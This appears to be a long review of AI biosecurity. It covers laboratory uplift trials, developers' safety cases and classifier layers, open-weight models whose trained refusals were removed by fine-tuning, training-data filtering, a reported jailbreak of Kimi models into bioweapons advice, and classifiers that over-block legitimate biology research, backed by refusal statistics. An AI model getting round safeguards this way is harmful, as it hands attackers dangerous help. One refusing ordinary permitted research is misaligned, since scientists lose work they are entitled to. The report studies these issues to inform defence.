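The models may still have helped. The researchers planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, but so few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When the researchers broke the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the model group than of the internet group completed the step in 21 cases. Pooling all the tasks, they estimate that a model multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest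 benefit is therefore likely and a very large one unlikely, at least for those models and users.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a much smaller pilot, in which about ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make bacteria produce a protein. One group had a reasoning model, and the other had only the internet. The model group did somewhat better, but with so few people the difference could easily have been due to chance.

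The UK Institute is more optimistic about what novices can do. In its internal studies, novices with a model succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks, and those who used it more succeeded more often. But its published account gives no success rate for a comparison group, and the link between use and success may arise because keen participants both ask more questions and work harder. Hong and colleagues found no link between heavy use and success at growing cells.

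### Why high test scores help so little

By late 2025 the best models scored a little over 80% on the UK Institute's questions about failed experiments, compared with 44% for experts. It seems odd that a novice with access to such a model should do no better in a laboratory than one without it.

This is partly because specialists write the test questions. Describing the symptoms of a failed experiment in the right technical terms is already much of the task, and a novice may not notice that something has gone wrong or may leave out the one detail that matters. Specialists can also recognise a bad answer. In the laboratory trial, models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The model group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but its requests were no more likely to be correct.

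Text is also a poor way to teach manual skills. In the laboratory trial, both the people with models and those without named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Models can now give advice on photographs of an experiment, and in mid-2025 the UK Institute saw one outperform experts at this for the first time, but 40% of the people with models in the trial never uploaded an image. Over the weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them grew more convinced that a model would have helped.

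Help with one part of a project can also leave the hardest part unchanged. Suppose, for illustration, that success requires a sound plan and skilled hands. A novice has a 50% chance of managing the first and a 10% chance of managing the second, and a model raises only the first, to 90%. The chance of success then rises from

0.5 × 0.1 = 5% to 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%

The plan is far better, but in a trial with 76 people in each group, about four would finish without the model and about seven with it. A trial of that size could not reliably distinguish that difference from chance.

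### Experts and newer models

A model's knowledge might help people with laboratory skills more than it helps novices, whose lack of those skills holds them back. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, describes an early OpenAI trial in which GPT-4 gave 100 participants, half of them PhD-level specialists, at most a mild benefit that was not statistically significant. Later models did better in Anthropic's trials with PhD-level biologists. Claude Opus 4.5 roughly doubled scores on a virology planning task. In 2026, experts using Claude Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario scored 0.64, compared with 0.37 for those using only the internet, though none of their plans was fully workable.

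These were also written exercises. The large laboratory trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant experience, so it can't show how much a model would help a trained biologist in the lab. This is a serious gap because a trained biologist needs much less help to become dangerous.

Models have also improved since the laboratory trial, whose participants mostly used OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. On virology questions with images, Anthropic's reported score rose from 0.483 in February 2026 to 0.58 for Mythos 5.1 in September. This improvement alone may not help novices much, because models were already well ahead of experts on such questions when the novices in Cambridge struggled.

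Agents could make more of a difference than higher scores. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an agent which chooses and runs specialised biology software could spare the user from having to learn it. The warning is based on conversations with experts, not a trial. But the novices were held back partly by failing to ask the right questions, and an agent doesn't depend on the user to do that at each step. If it could also direct automated laboratory equipment, the user's lack of manual skill would matter less too. Partly for this reason, Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case.

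### The argument for releasing a model

In a safety case, a developer combines these findings with the evidence on safeguards. The developer argues that the safeguards stop most people from getting dangerous help, that the help would add only a limited amount to what an attacker could already do, and that the attacker would still need materials, a laboratory and practical skill.

Anthropic has published the most detailed version of this argument. The company assumes that an attacker without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that stops working after a day or degrades the answers would be of little use. The safeguards therefore mainly have to prevent universal jailbreaks that leave the model's ability intact. Anthropic argues that these are hard to find and that it can fix the weaknesses they exploit. In May 2025 it predicted that a highly effective,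 publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

The prediction relied on fast repairs. In one experiment, Anthropic generated variations on older attacks, retrained a classifier on them and tested it on newer attacks. Their success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, and building the new classifier took less than an hour. But false positives rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of harmless but advanced biology questions.

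By February 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public since the previous May, which was better than it had predicted. But jailbreaks that testers reported privately took longer to fix than the company had hoped. It had also given less priority to checking conversations after they had taken place, because the results had not been useful enough, although four months later it began storing business customers' conversations for such checks. Overall, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible".

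The argument is weakest where it depends on the attacker's behaviour. Anthropic concedes that someone might get a good plan in a single session and carry it out without further help, in which case even a short-lived jailbreak could be enough. It also acknowledges that it doesn't know how skilled attackers would be, that experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, and that its tests use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

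Physical barriers are the least measured part of the case. Participants in the Cambridge trial were given a fully equipped and stocked laboratory. A real attacker would have to find a laboratory and supplies without attracting attention. This should make success rarer than in the trial, but a model might also help with the search, which the trial did not test.

### Why the layers cannot simply be multiplied

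It is tempting to turn such a case into a multiplication. Suppose that three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

or one request in a thousand. But the correct formula uses the rate at which each layer misses the requests that earlier layers have already missed:

share that gets through = m1 × (m2, given a miss by layer 1) × (m3, given a miss by layers 1 and 2)

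If the same requests defeat all three layers, the 10% of harmful requests that get past the first layer also get past the other two. That is a hundred times as many as would get through if the layers failed independently. If each later layer catches half of what reaches it, 2.5% get through. Each layer's separate miss rate is the same in all three cases, so testing the layers one at a time can't show which case applies.

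There are good reasons to expect safeguard layers to fail on some of the same requests. Developers may train several layers on similar examples, which leaves them with similar blind spots. Layers can also share software, as they did on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, where one setting turned off both the blocking and the logging. Above all, attackers keep searching until they find a request that passes every layer.

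The same mistake can occur between the larger parts of the argument. In the test by Zhu and colleagues, most of the 28 jailbreaks either failed against the classifier or damaged the model, but the strongest did neither. An average over all 28 would make successful misuse look very unlikely. Attackers differ in a similar way, since someone skilled enough to find a new jailbreak, or rich enough to buy one, is also more likely than most people to have access to a laboratory and to understand the answers.

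A developer can also count one barrier twice by lowering the risk estimate because laboratory uplift is small, then lowering it again because novices lack tacit knowledge. Novices need that practical skill to finish a laboratory trial, so a low success rate already reflects their lack of it.

The remedy is to attack the complete system and measure what gets through, as bounty participants and government testers do. These tests still miss routes that nobody thought to try, such as Anthropic's feedback platforms. In both its 2025 and 2026 reports, the company had expected its output classifiers to be down only rarely.

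### Who checks the argument

Companies write their own safety cases, choose the evidence and decide whether it is good enough. Outsiders can usually check only what the companies publish.

Outside reviewers examined Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. They agreed that the model probably did not meet the CB-2 threshold, which is the ability to replace the rare specialists needed for a new weapon. They were less satisfied with how the company reached that judgement, because it depended heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts. They also suspected that one automated test, on designing RNA sequences, had underestimated the model. By their estimate, the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, and the model might have scored higher with more attempts.

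Their main complaint was that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks before release, although it had given outside groups a near-final version to examine for other dangers. They recommended that an assessor see all the unpublished data behind the judgement, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. They cited SecureBio's review of a recent Anthropic Risk Report as an example.

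This kind of review can find faults in the reasoning of a safety case, such as an unsupported assumption about attackers. It differs from SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra, in which SecureBio tested the safeguards directly. SecureBio is well qualified to do both, but it isn't completely independent of Anthropic, because it helped develop Anthropic's account of how an attack might happen and wrote some of the tests Anthropic uses to measure its models.

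Outside checks may soon become routine. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitment is voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may have to start without them. Some checks mainly require technical access, such as checking whether the classifiers run on every route to a model. Deciding whether an uplift of 2.53 is safely below 2.8 would also require an auditor to understand biology and statistics.

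## Models whose weights anyone can download

A safety case for Claude or ChatGPT depends on the company's control of the model. Every question passes through the company's systems, where it can screen the text and close the user's account. Developers of open-weight models give up that control by publishing the model's parameters, or weights, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run.

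Most safeguards stop working when people can download a model's weights and run it privately. A classifier is a separate program, so they can leave it out. The developer's reviewers never see their conversations, and the developer can't block them by banning an account because they don't need one. If testers find a weakness, the developer can fix the next version but not the copies that people already have.

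The largest open-weight models need data-centre processors, which most people would have to rent. A company that hosts such a model can add filters and keep records, but an attacker can look for a host that does neither.

### Why trained refusals come off

Refusal training does stay with the weights because it changes the parameters themselves, but further training can change them again. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that compares this kind of training to a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. Removing the wrapper takes far less work than building the abilities did. Researchers have designed safeguards to resist retraining, but these usually fail within several hundred training steps, each of which slightly adjusts the parameters based on a batch of examples.

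OpenAI gave its open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, an extra round of training that cut its refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Its scores on general science questions stayed about the same. The refusal rates that outside researchers measured for GPT-OSS-120B therefore apply only to the model as OpenAI released it.

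Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Organisations often train an open-weight model further on their own documents, which can undo some of its safety training even when the documents are harmless.

In a December 2025 talk, Davies reported "much, much less progress" on safeguards when attackers can alter the weights directly. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports the same conclusion from the UK AI Security Institute's Trends Report, and adds that open models had considerably narrowed the gap in ability with closed ones. A written summary of Davies's talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, but doesn't explain how this was measured. Davies did not give the figure in the talk. The ratio could mislead anyway, because someone who has trained the refusals out of a model no longer needs a jailbreak.

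### Leaving the knowledge out

The main alternative is to keep hazardous biology out of the training data, so that the model learns less of it. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this in 2025. They trained several language models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens.

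The filter has two stages. Software first looks for terms common in dual-use biology papers. Documents with fewer than two such terms, more than 90% of the total, stay in the training data. A small classifier can then examine the rest and remove only those about hazardous subjects. In the final part of training, the keyword list alone removed 9.36% of documents, while the list and classifier together removed 4.96%. The classifier therefore labelled nearly half of the keyword matches harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

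The researchers tested the models with a public set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original test, against 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no overall loss outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

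The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on two passes through 24,453 documents about dual-use biology, a total of 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as the best earlier safeguards. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, another safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous material.

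An attacker could do much more retraining than this. The longest run took two processors about 17 hours, or 34 processor-hours. Filtering the data had taken 80 processors about a day and a half, or 2,880 processor-hours. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training material to be the scarce resource. The question set and documents they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and these were fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. Nobody has measured how much truly dangerous material an attacker would need, and a state programme may already have some.

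These models were also small and weak, and they weren't trained as chatbots. The unfiltered one scored only about 50% on the original biology test. The study can't rule out that a much larger model could work out some of the missing knowledge from the general biology it still has.

### When the prompt supplies the missing facts

A model trained on filtered data can still use the removed information if it is supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. A filtered model connected to a search engine could find much of the missing material and use it in the same way.

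Circuit breaking worked better here because it made the models worse at using dangerous information even when they were given the answer. A model with both safeguards resisted more kinds of attack than one with either alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it text containing the answer.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search can find the information, the user could have read it without a model. But a model may still be able to sort through published sources for a novice. Filtering protects best against dangerous knowledge that is hard to find or that an attacker doesn't know to look for.

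Filtering training data also seems to work better for removing facts than for removing behaviour. Other researchers filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can learn a general tendency, such as rudeness or a willingness to comply, from almost any text, whereas a precise scientific fact appears in only a few documents. They also tried adding false biology to the training data, but this worked no better than filtering alone.

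By August 2025, several large developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the result. OpenAI's experience suggests that partial filtering has little effect. For GPT-OSS-120B, the company filtered out hazardous biosecurity material and roughly halved the text from several other biology sources. Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. One likely reason is that a model can still learn a fact from the texts that remain.

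### OpenAI's worst-case test

Most developers of open-weight models had estimated the danger by measuring how often the released version refused. Before publishing GPT-OSS-120B in August 2025, OpenAI went further and tried to build the most dangerous version an attacker could make from it.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, trained it on expert biology data and taught it to use a web browser better. OpenAI did not release this version.

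The researchers compared the retrained model with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company rated below its High threshold in biology, and with three open-weight models from China: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On OpenAI's biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On four tests by SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

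Retraining raised scores most on questions the released model had refused. On long-answer questions about biological threats, the released model scored 0 because it declined them all, while the retrained one beat the experts' score of about 20%. The retrained model remained below expert level at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, despite extra training in that skill.

OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High threshold. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another open-weight model already scored about as well as GPT-OSS-120B on most of the biology tests. Both findings contributed to the decision to publish.

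If anything, the comparison with open models was strict on GPT-OSS-120B, because OpenAI did not retrain the Chinese models, and their worst-case versions would probably have scored higher. A more serious limit is that the test covered only what OpenAI could do in 2025, while attackers will still be able to use the weights with later methods and better data. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that restoring the filtered documents might have made the model more capable.

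Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models. Suppose five developers in turn each release a model that scores 3 points above the best open one. Each can truthfully call its contribution small, but together they have raised the best open model's score by 15 points. Developers therefore also need an absolute limit. Wallace and colleagues expect that if progress continues, even small open-weight models may eventually reach the High threshold.

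### Tests of leading Chinese models

GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined it that July. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) found that the model answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models in the test, though less often than other Chinese models. Publicly known jailbreaks often made the model's answers less detailed.

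CAISI downloaded the weights and ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any added filters. It tested the American models through their usual services, with the companies' filters on. These setups reflect what a user of each model would encounter, but the comparison can't show whether Z.ai's refusal training was less thorough, or how well Z.ai's own hosted service is protected. CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place, so it describes the results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. The biology test measured how willing the models were to answer and how much detail they gave, not whether the answers were correct.

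Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. They tested a hosted model and finished before the planned release of the weights. The assessment covered only cyberattacks. K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading American models, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

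In July, the security company Mindgard jailbroke Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm and got advice from them on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that a jailbroken Kimi would then offer recommendations on other harmful subjects without being asked, according to bdnews24's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), which relays a BBC report.

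Mindgard wrote to Moonshot on 27 July and again a week later, and published its findings on 12 September. Mindgard said it heard from Moonshot only after the BBC asked for comment in September. Moonshot said it welcomed outside scrutiny and was talking to Mindgard, and it began an internal review. It also told Mindgard that its models had a "high refusal rate" for such requests in its own tests.

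Both accounts may be true, because a model can refuse most plain requests and still comply when jailbroken. The news report contains no success rate, number of attempts or expert judgement of the answers, and it doesn't specify how Mindgard ran the models. At least part of the test probably took place on Moonshot's own service, because Moonshot did not plan to release K3's weights until late July and Mindgard warned that an attacker could use a compromised K2.6 to run code on Moonshot's computing infrastructure. Moonshot can repair a weakness in its service but not in the copies of K2.6 on other people's machines.

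### The dispute over open release

Supporters of open-weight models point out that researchers can examine them, that people can use them without depending on a few large companies, and that the community can find and correct faults. Open models also help research on safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues released theirs so that others could study what filtering does inside a network, which outsiders can't do with Claude or ChatGPT. A laboratory with confidential data can also run an open model without sending anything to an outside company.

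The main argument against releasing a model's weights is that no one can reverse it. A company that discovers its hosted model is more dangerous than it thought can restrict the model that day, but the developer of an open model cannot delete the copies other people have downloaded. If a developer withholds a model by mistake, researchers lose some time, and the developer can release it later. This favours caution when a model is near a dangerous threshold, but it is a weak argument for withholding a model that adds nothing to what people can already download.

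National rules face a similar difficulty, because an American ban on open releases would not remove Chinese models from the internet. One article in Just Security proposes the same testing standards for all models, open or closed, American or foreign, and predicts that no current Chinese model would come close to passing. It notes that the US standards agency could publish these standards but not make them binding. A second article there, *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, also argues for applying the same safety rules to Chinese and American models. For open-weight models, such rules would have to include retraining tests like OpenAI's, since testing only the released version would mostly measure a safeguard that users can remove.

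Garraghan and Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, want more done to identify and prosecute people who misuse AI. This could deter some people, but when someone runs a model privately, investigators don't have the kind of conversation records that exposed the research projects on Claude. They would have to rely on other traces, such as purchases of materials.

### How much time closed models' safeguards buy

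If Claude or ChatGPT refuses a request, the user can take it to an open model. The remaining protection therefore depends on how far the best open model lags behind the best closed ones.

| Comparison | Ability measured | Estimated lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 (CAISI) | Overall | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 (CAISI) | Cyberattacks | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 (UK AI Security Institute) | Long, multi-step cyberattacks | Just under 7 months |
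| Open and closed models generally (research cited by O'Brien and colleagues) | Overall | 6 to 12 months |

The third estimate comes from Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who argues that open models sometimes look stronger on narrow tasks than they are on long ones. If that is also true in biology, the lag for a whole weapons project would be longer than test scores suggest. None of the four estimates measures biology separately.

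Safeguards on a closed model can delay access to a dangerous ability until open models catch up. If a closed model gains the ability in January and open models follow six months later, its safeguards keep the ability from most attackers until about July. After that, attackers can get it from an open model, however strong the closed model's safeguards are. Safeguards on the newest closed models still limit access to abilities that open models lack.

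In biology, part of this delay may already be over. By June 2026 anyone could download GLM-5.2, whose overall ability CAISI puts level with GPT-5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 five months after ChatGPT agent, the first system it treated as High in biology. GLM-5.2 still may not meet the High threshold, because its biological knowledge may lag behind its other abilities. CAISI did not check whether its biology answers were right. A worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on its own model could show whether GLM-5.2 meets the threshold.

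Governments and companies can use the delay to strengthen defences that would hinder an attacker whatever model they used, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and detecting outbreaks faster. Wallace and colleagues call for technologies that make society more resilient to biological threats. But a few months is a short time even to find out how dangerous a model is. The large laboratory trial in Cambridge tested novices with the models of mid-2025, and its results appeared in 2026. With open models about six months behind closed ones, an open model of similar ability may already be available by the time there is evidence of what a closed model can do for a novice.

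## The cost to legitimate research, and access for vetted scientists

Safeguards on closed models provide months of protection, but they also block legitimate questions, many of them from scientists. Scientists' questions far outnumber attackers' questions and resemble them more than other users' questions do. Developers have tried to reduce this problem by making classifiers more precise and by loosening them for researchers whose identity and purpose they have checked.

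### Why most flags fall on innocent users

Suppose, for illustration, that people have 10 million exchanges with a model, that 100 of these are harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones. If it also misfires on 0.05% of the rest, it flags 95 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones. The share of flags that are correct is then

95 ÷ (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%

With a false-positive rate of 0.38%, the classifier flags about 38,000 harmless exchanges, and the share of flags that are correct drops to about 0.25%. The number of harmful exchanges is made up because nobody knows the real number, but both false-positive rates are close to figures Anthropic has reported for its classifiers.

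Catching more of the harmful exchanges would barely raise the share of flags that are correct. If the classifier caught all 100, that share would still be below 2%. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 harmless exchanges.

A classifier can still be worth having when nearly all its flags are wrong. In the first case, blocking every flagged exchange stops 95 harmful ones and interrupts 5,000 harmless ones. This is worthwhile if a harmful answer does more than about 53 times as much damage as a needless block. In the second case, it has to do about 400 times as much. Either ratio is easy to accept when the possible damage is an epidemic.

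But the calculation assumes that each harmful answer would have helped an attacker, and that the attacker could not have found the same help elsewhere. It is also an average, so it doesn't show that every subject on a blocked list should be there. Blocking questions about how cells produce energy, for example, turns away more harmless questions and stops almost no attackers.

False positives also cluster by subject. If 2% of the 10 million exchanges concern biology, and all 5,000 false flags fall among them, the false-positive rate for biology is 2.5%, fifty times the overall rate. If a researcher has a model carry out a 20-step analysis, and each step has a 2.5% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one interruption is about 40%.

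### Claude Fable 5 at launch

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent almost every biology question to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had found that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give someone developing a weapon help they could not find elsewhere.

Users soon found that the block was broad. The technology site Silicon Canals reported that journalists at The Verge and Business Insider had triggered it with questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines, prions and the basic mechanisms of cancer. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, triggered the classifier at the start of new sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, even when the only input was "Hello". This was probably because the classifiers also check stored memory and connected files, such as a folder of epidemic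 models. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some sessions stopped partway through a task and that the over-blocking became a running joke.

Fallback can also make research results harder to interpret. In Anthropic's chat apps, users see a notice when the model changes, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until they switch back. The change was easier to miss in Claude Code. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* says the tool recorded each switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so independent evaluators of Fable 5 had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. Developers who reached Fable 5 through their own software got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback themselves.

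A scientist who doesn't notice a switch between models may credit one model with an analysis that two produced. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), by IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that advises life-science companies on AI, recommends recording the exact model and time of every result and repeating any important analysis.

### What the August rewrite changed

The rewritten classifier rules of August 2026 cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. IntuitionLabs quotes a footnote that gives the overall drop in fallbacks for each product. Dividing those figures by 85% shows roughly what share of the earlier fallbacks concerned biology.

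| Product | Drop in all fallbacks | Implied share of earlier fallbacks that concerned biology |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai (chat) | 67% | 79% |
| Cowork (office tasks) | 55% | 65% |
| Claude Code (programming) | 17% | 20% |
| Claude Platform (developers' own software) | 7% | 8% |

The last column assumes that the 85% applies equally to every product and that nothing else changed. If so, biology caused most of the fallbacks in ordinary chat, while programmers mostly triggered other safeguards, presumably those against cyberattacks. The small drops for Claude Code and the Claude Platform don't mean that biologists who use those products gained less than others.

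Anthropic said the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but did not publish a false-negative rate. A developer can cut fallbacks by making the classifier better at telling harmless questions from harmful ones, or by flagging fewer questions overall. Without a before-and-after test on harmful questions, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% reduction came from each. They also can't tell how many needless fallbacks remain, because Anthropic did not publish the starting rate.

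The closest figure to a false-negative rate comes from a benchmark by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Anthropic's safeguards refused 94.2% of its hazardous prompts, according to IntuitionLabs. If that rate holds for the current classifier, about one hazardous prompt in 17 gets through. A single measurement can't show whether the rewrite let more through than before.

The update helped patients, students and doctors most and professional researchers least, because virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted, and much drug development falls under one of the three. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The company's own scientists faced fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, from the same month, presents results obtained with Mythos and Opus models, and notes that the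 company's most capable model blocked life-science research tasks for its users.

The improvement carried over to Fable 5.1 in September, and Anthropic advertised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions. By then the blocks had become a commercial problem. Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

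### What Fable 5.2 still withholds

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes much the same arrangement for the model released in November 2026. Many biology questions still go to Opus 5, even though Anthropic now sells the newer Opus 5.5. Teams can apply for adjusted safeguards if the safeguards hinder their legitimate work.

Anthropic's benchmark results, though a rough measure, suggest that stricter safeguards only slightly reduce a model's usefulness for science as a whole. On a general test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, while Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene.

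However, an average across the sciences can hide a large loss in one field. On a test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, Anthropic lists a score of 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and none for Fable 5.2. Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% on the same test with its safeguards off, only 2.5 points below Mythos. A vetted scientist would do well with either model, but a scientist without vetted access gets neither result, so for protein design, removing safeguards may matter more than the choice of model.

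### Refusals of ordinary research across companies

Anthropic's restrictions are unusually broad, but complaints about safeguards predate Fable 5. In its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, drew on interviews suggesting that safeguards often restrict benevolent use in computational biology. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers.

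The most systematic comparison is by Weidener and colleagues, who in May 2026 tested 19 models on 141 protein-design tasks as well as the 15 plainly harmful requests. They wrote the protein-design tasks in sets of three, each asking for the same kind of work on a harmless human protein, a protein from a more dangerous microbe such as the one that causes tuberculosis, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen. Since only the target changed, a difference in refusals within a set reflects how the model or its filter rated the target's risk.

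Outright refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher through Anthropic's service than through the others. That estimate is imprecise because the test included only four Claude models. After allowing for similarities among answers from the same model, the researchers estimated that the true ratio was between about 6 and 78. Whether a company was American, European or Asian did not predict how often its models refused, although the test included only one European model, from Mistral.

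A high refusal rate would be easier to defend if the refusals fell mainly on risky tasks. To check this, Weidener and colleagues used a measure called Youden's J, which here amounts to

J = share of dual-use tasks refused − share of harmless tasks refused

A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or nothing. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, though it ranked only seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier Opus versions but was no better at spotting dual-use tasks, so by the formula it must have refused many more harmless ones. As with the plainly harmful requests, nearly all of Anthropic's refusals seem to have come from its filter.

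Youden's J counts every refusal of a dual-use task as a success, which makes it a flawed guide to good behaviour. One of those tasks asked for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, a sensible first step towards an antidote. A model with a high score may therefore be refusing to help the people who develop treatments. The measure also ignores partial help, even though half of the 18 leading models in the comparison often hedged on dual-use tasks while still giving some assistance.

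Refusal rates also depend on the general instructions that precede each question. Weidener and colleagues tried four versions of these instructions. Rates for the two Claude models they retested moved by at most 6.7 percentage points, while rates for three models from other companies moved by between 26.7 and 86.7 points. A laboratory that finds one of those three models unhelpful may be able to solve the problem by describing its work differently in the instructions, but an attacker could do the same.

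When research runs as a chain of automated steps, one refusal can end the whole job. In an earlier test that Weidener and colleagues cite, six models had to operate two standard protein-design programs, and three refused every task. The filter around GPT-5.5 blocked 40% of routine research tasks in the test by Wintermute and colleagues, so it would stop most such chains at an early step. Both studies predate the newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models, so the ranking may already be different.

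### How vetted access works

Better classifiers will still hinder some legitimate research, because a vaccine developer and an attacker can send the same words. Vetting users adds evidence that the words don't contain. In the illustrative example above, one exchange in 100,000 is harmful. If checks can identify a group of users who are 100 times less likely than average to cause harm, the rate for that group is one in 10 million, which is low enough for the AI developer to answer questions that it would block from a stranger.

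Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, organisations can apply, but individuals acting alone cannot. An authorised representative fills in a form describing the organisation and its planned work. OpenAI requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. It can ask for more documents before approving an application and at any time afterwards.

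The organisation then signs terms that cover channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who watches for insider threats. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects that someone has misused its access.

Approval covers only the uses named in the application, which can include drug, vaccine and diagnostic development, genome analysis, public-health work and supervised teaching. The programme loosens safeguards on OpenAI's mainline models. Organisations that want the company's most capable biology models have to apply separately for GPT-Rosalind.

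OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes another route, for selected institutions that already have a service agreement, and is the clearest about what stays blocked. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still withhold anything associated with turning an agent into a weapon, and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse.

Anthropic's counterpart is the Life Sciences Verification Program. In early September 2026 it was an invitation-only trial, according to IntuitionLabs, and by November Anthropic was asking researchers to apply. Approved scientists can use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology. These models still run classifiers. Those on Mythos cover the same categories of harm as Fable's but are set to permit more.

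| | Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | OpenAI's Special Access Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Life-science researchers and teams | Organisations, through an authorised person | Selected institutions with a service agreement |
| What the company checks | Described only in general terms | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply, purpose | Biosafety and security controls, intended use |
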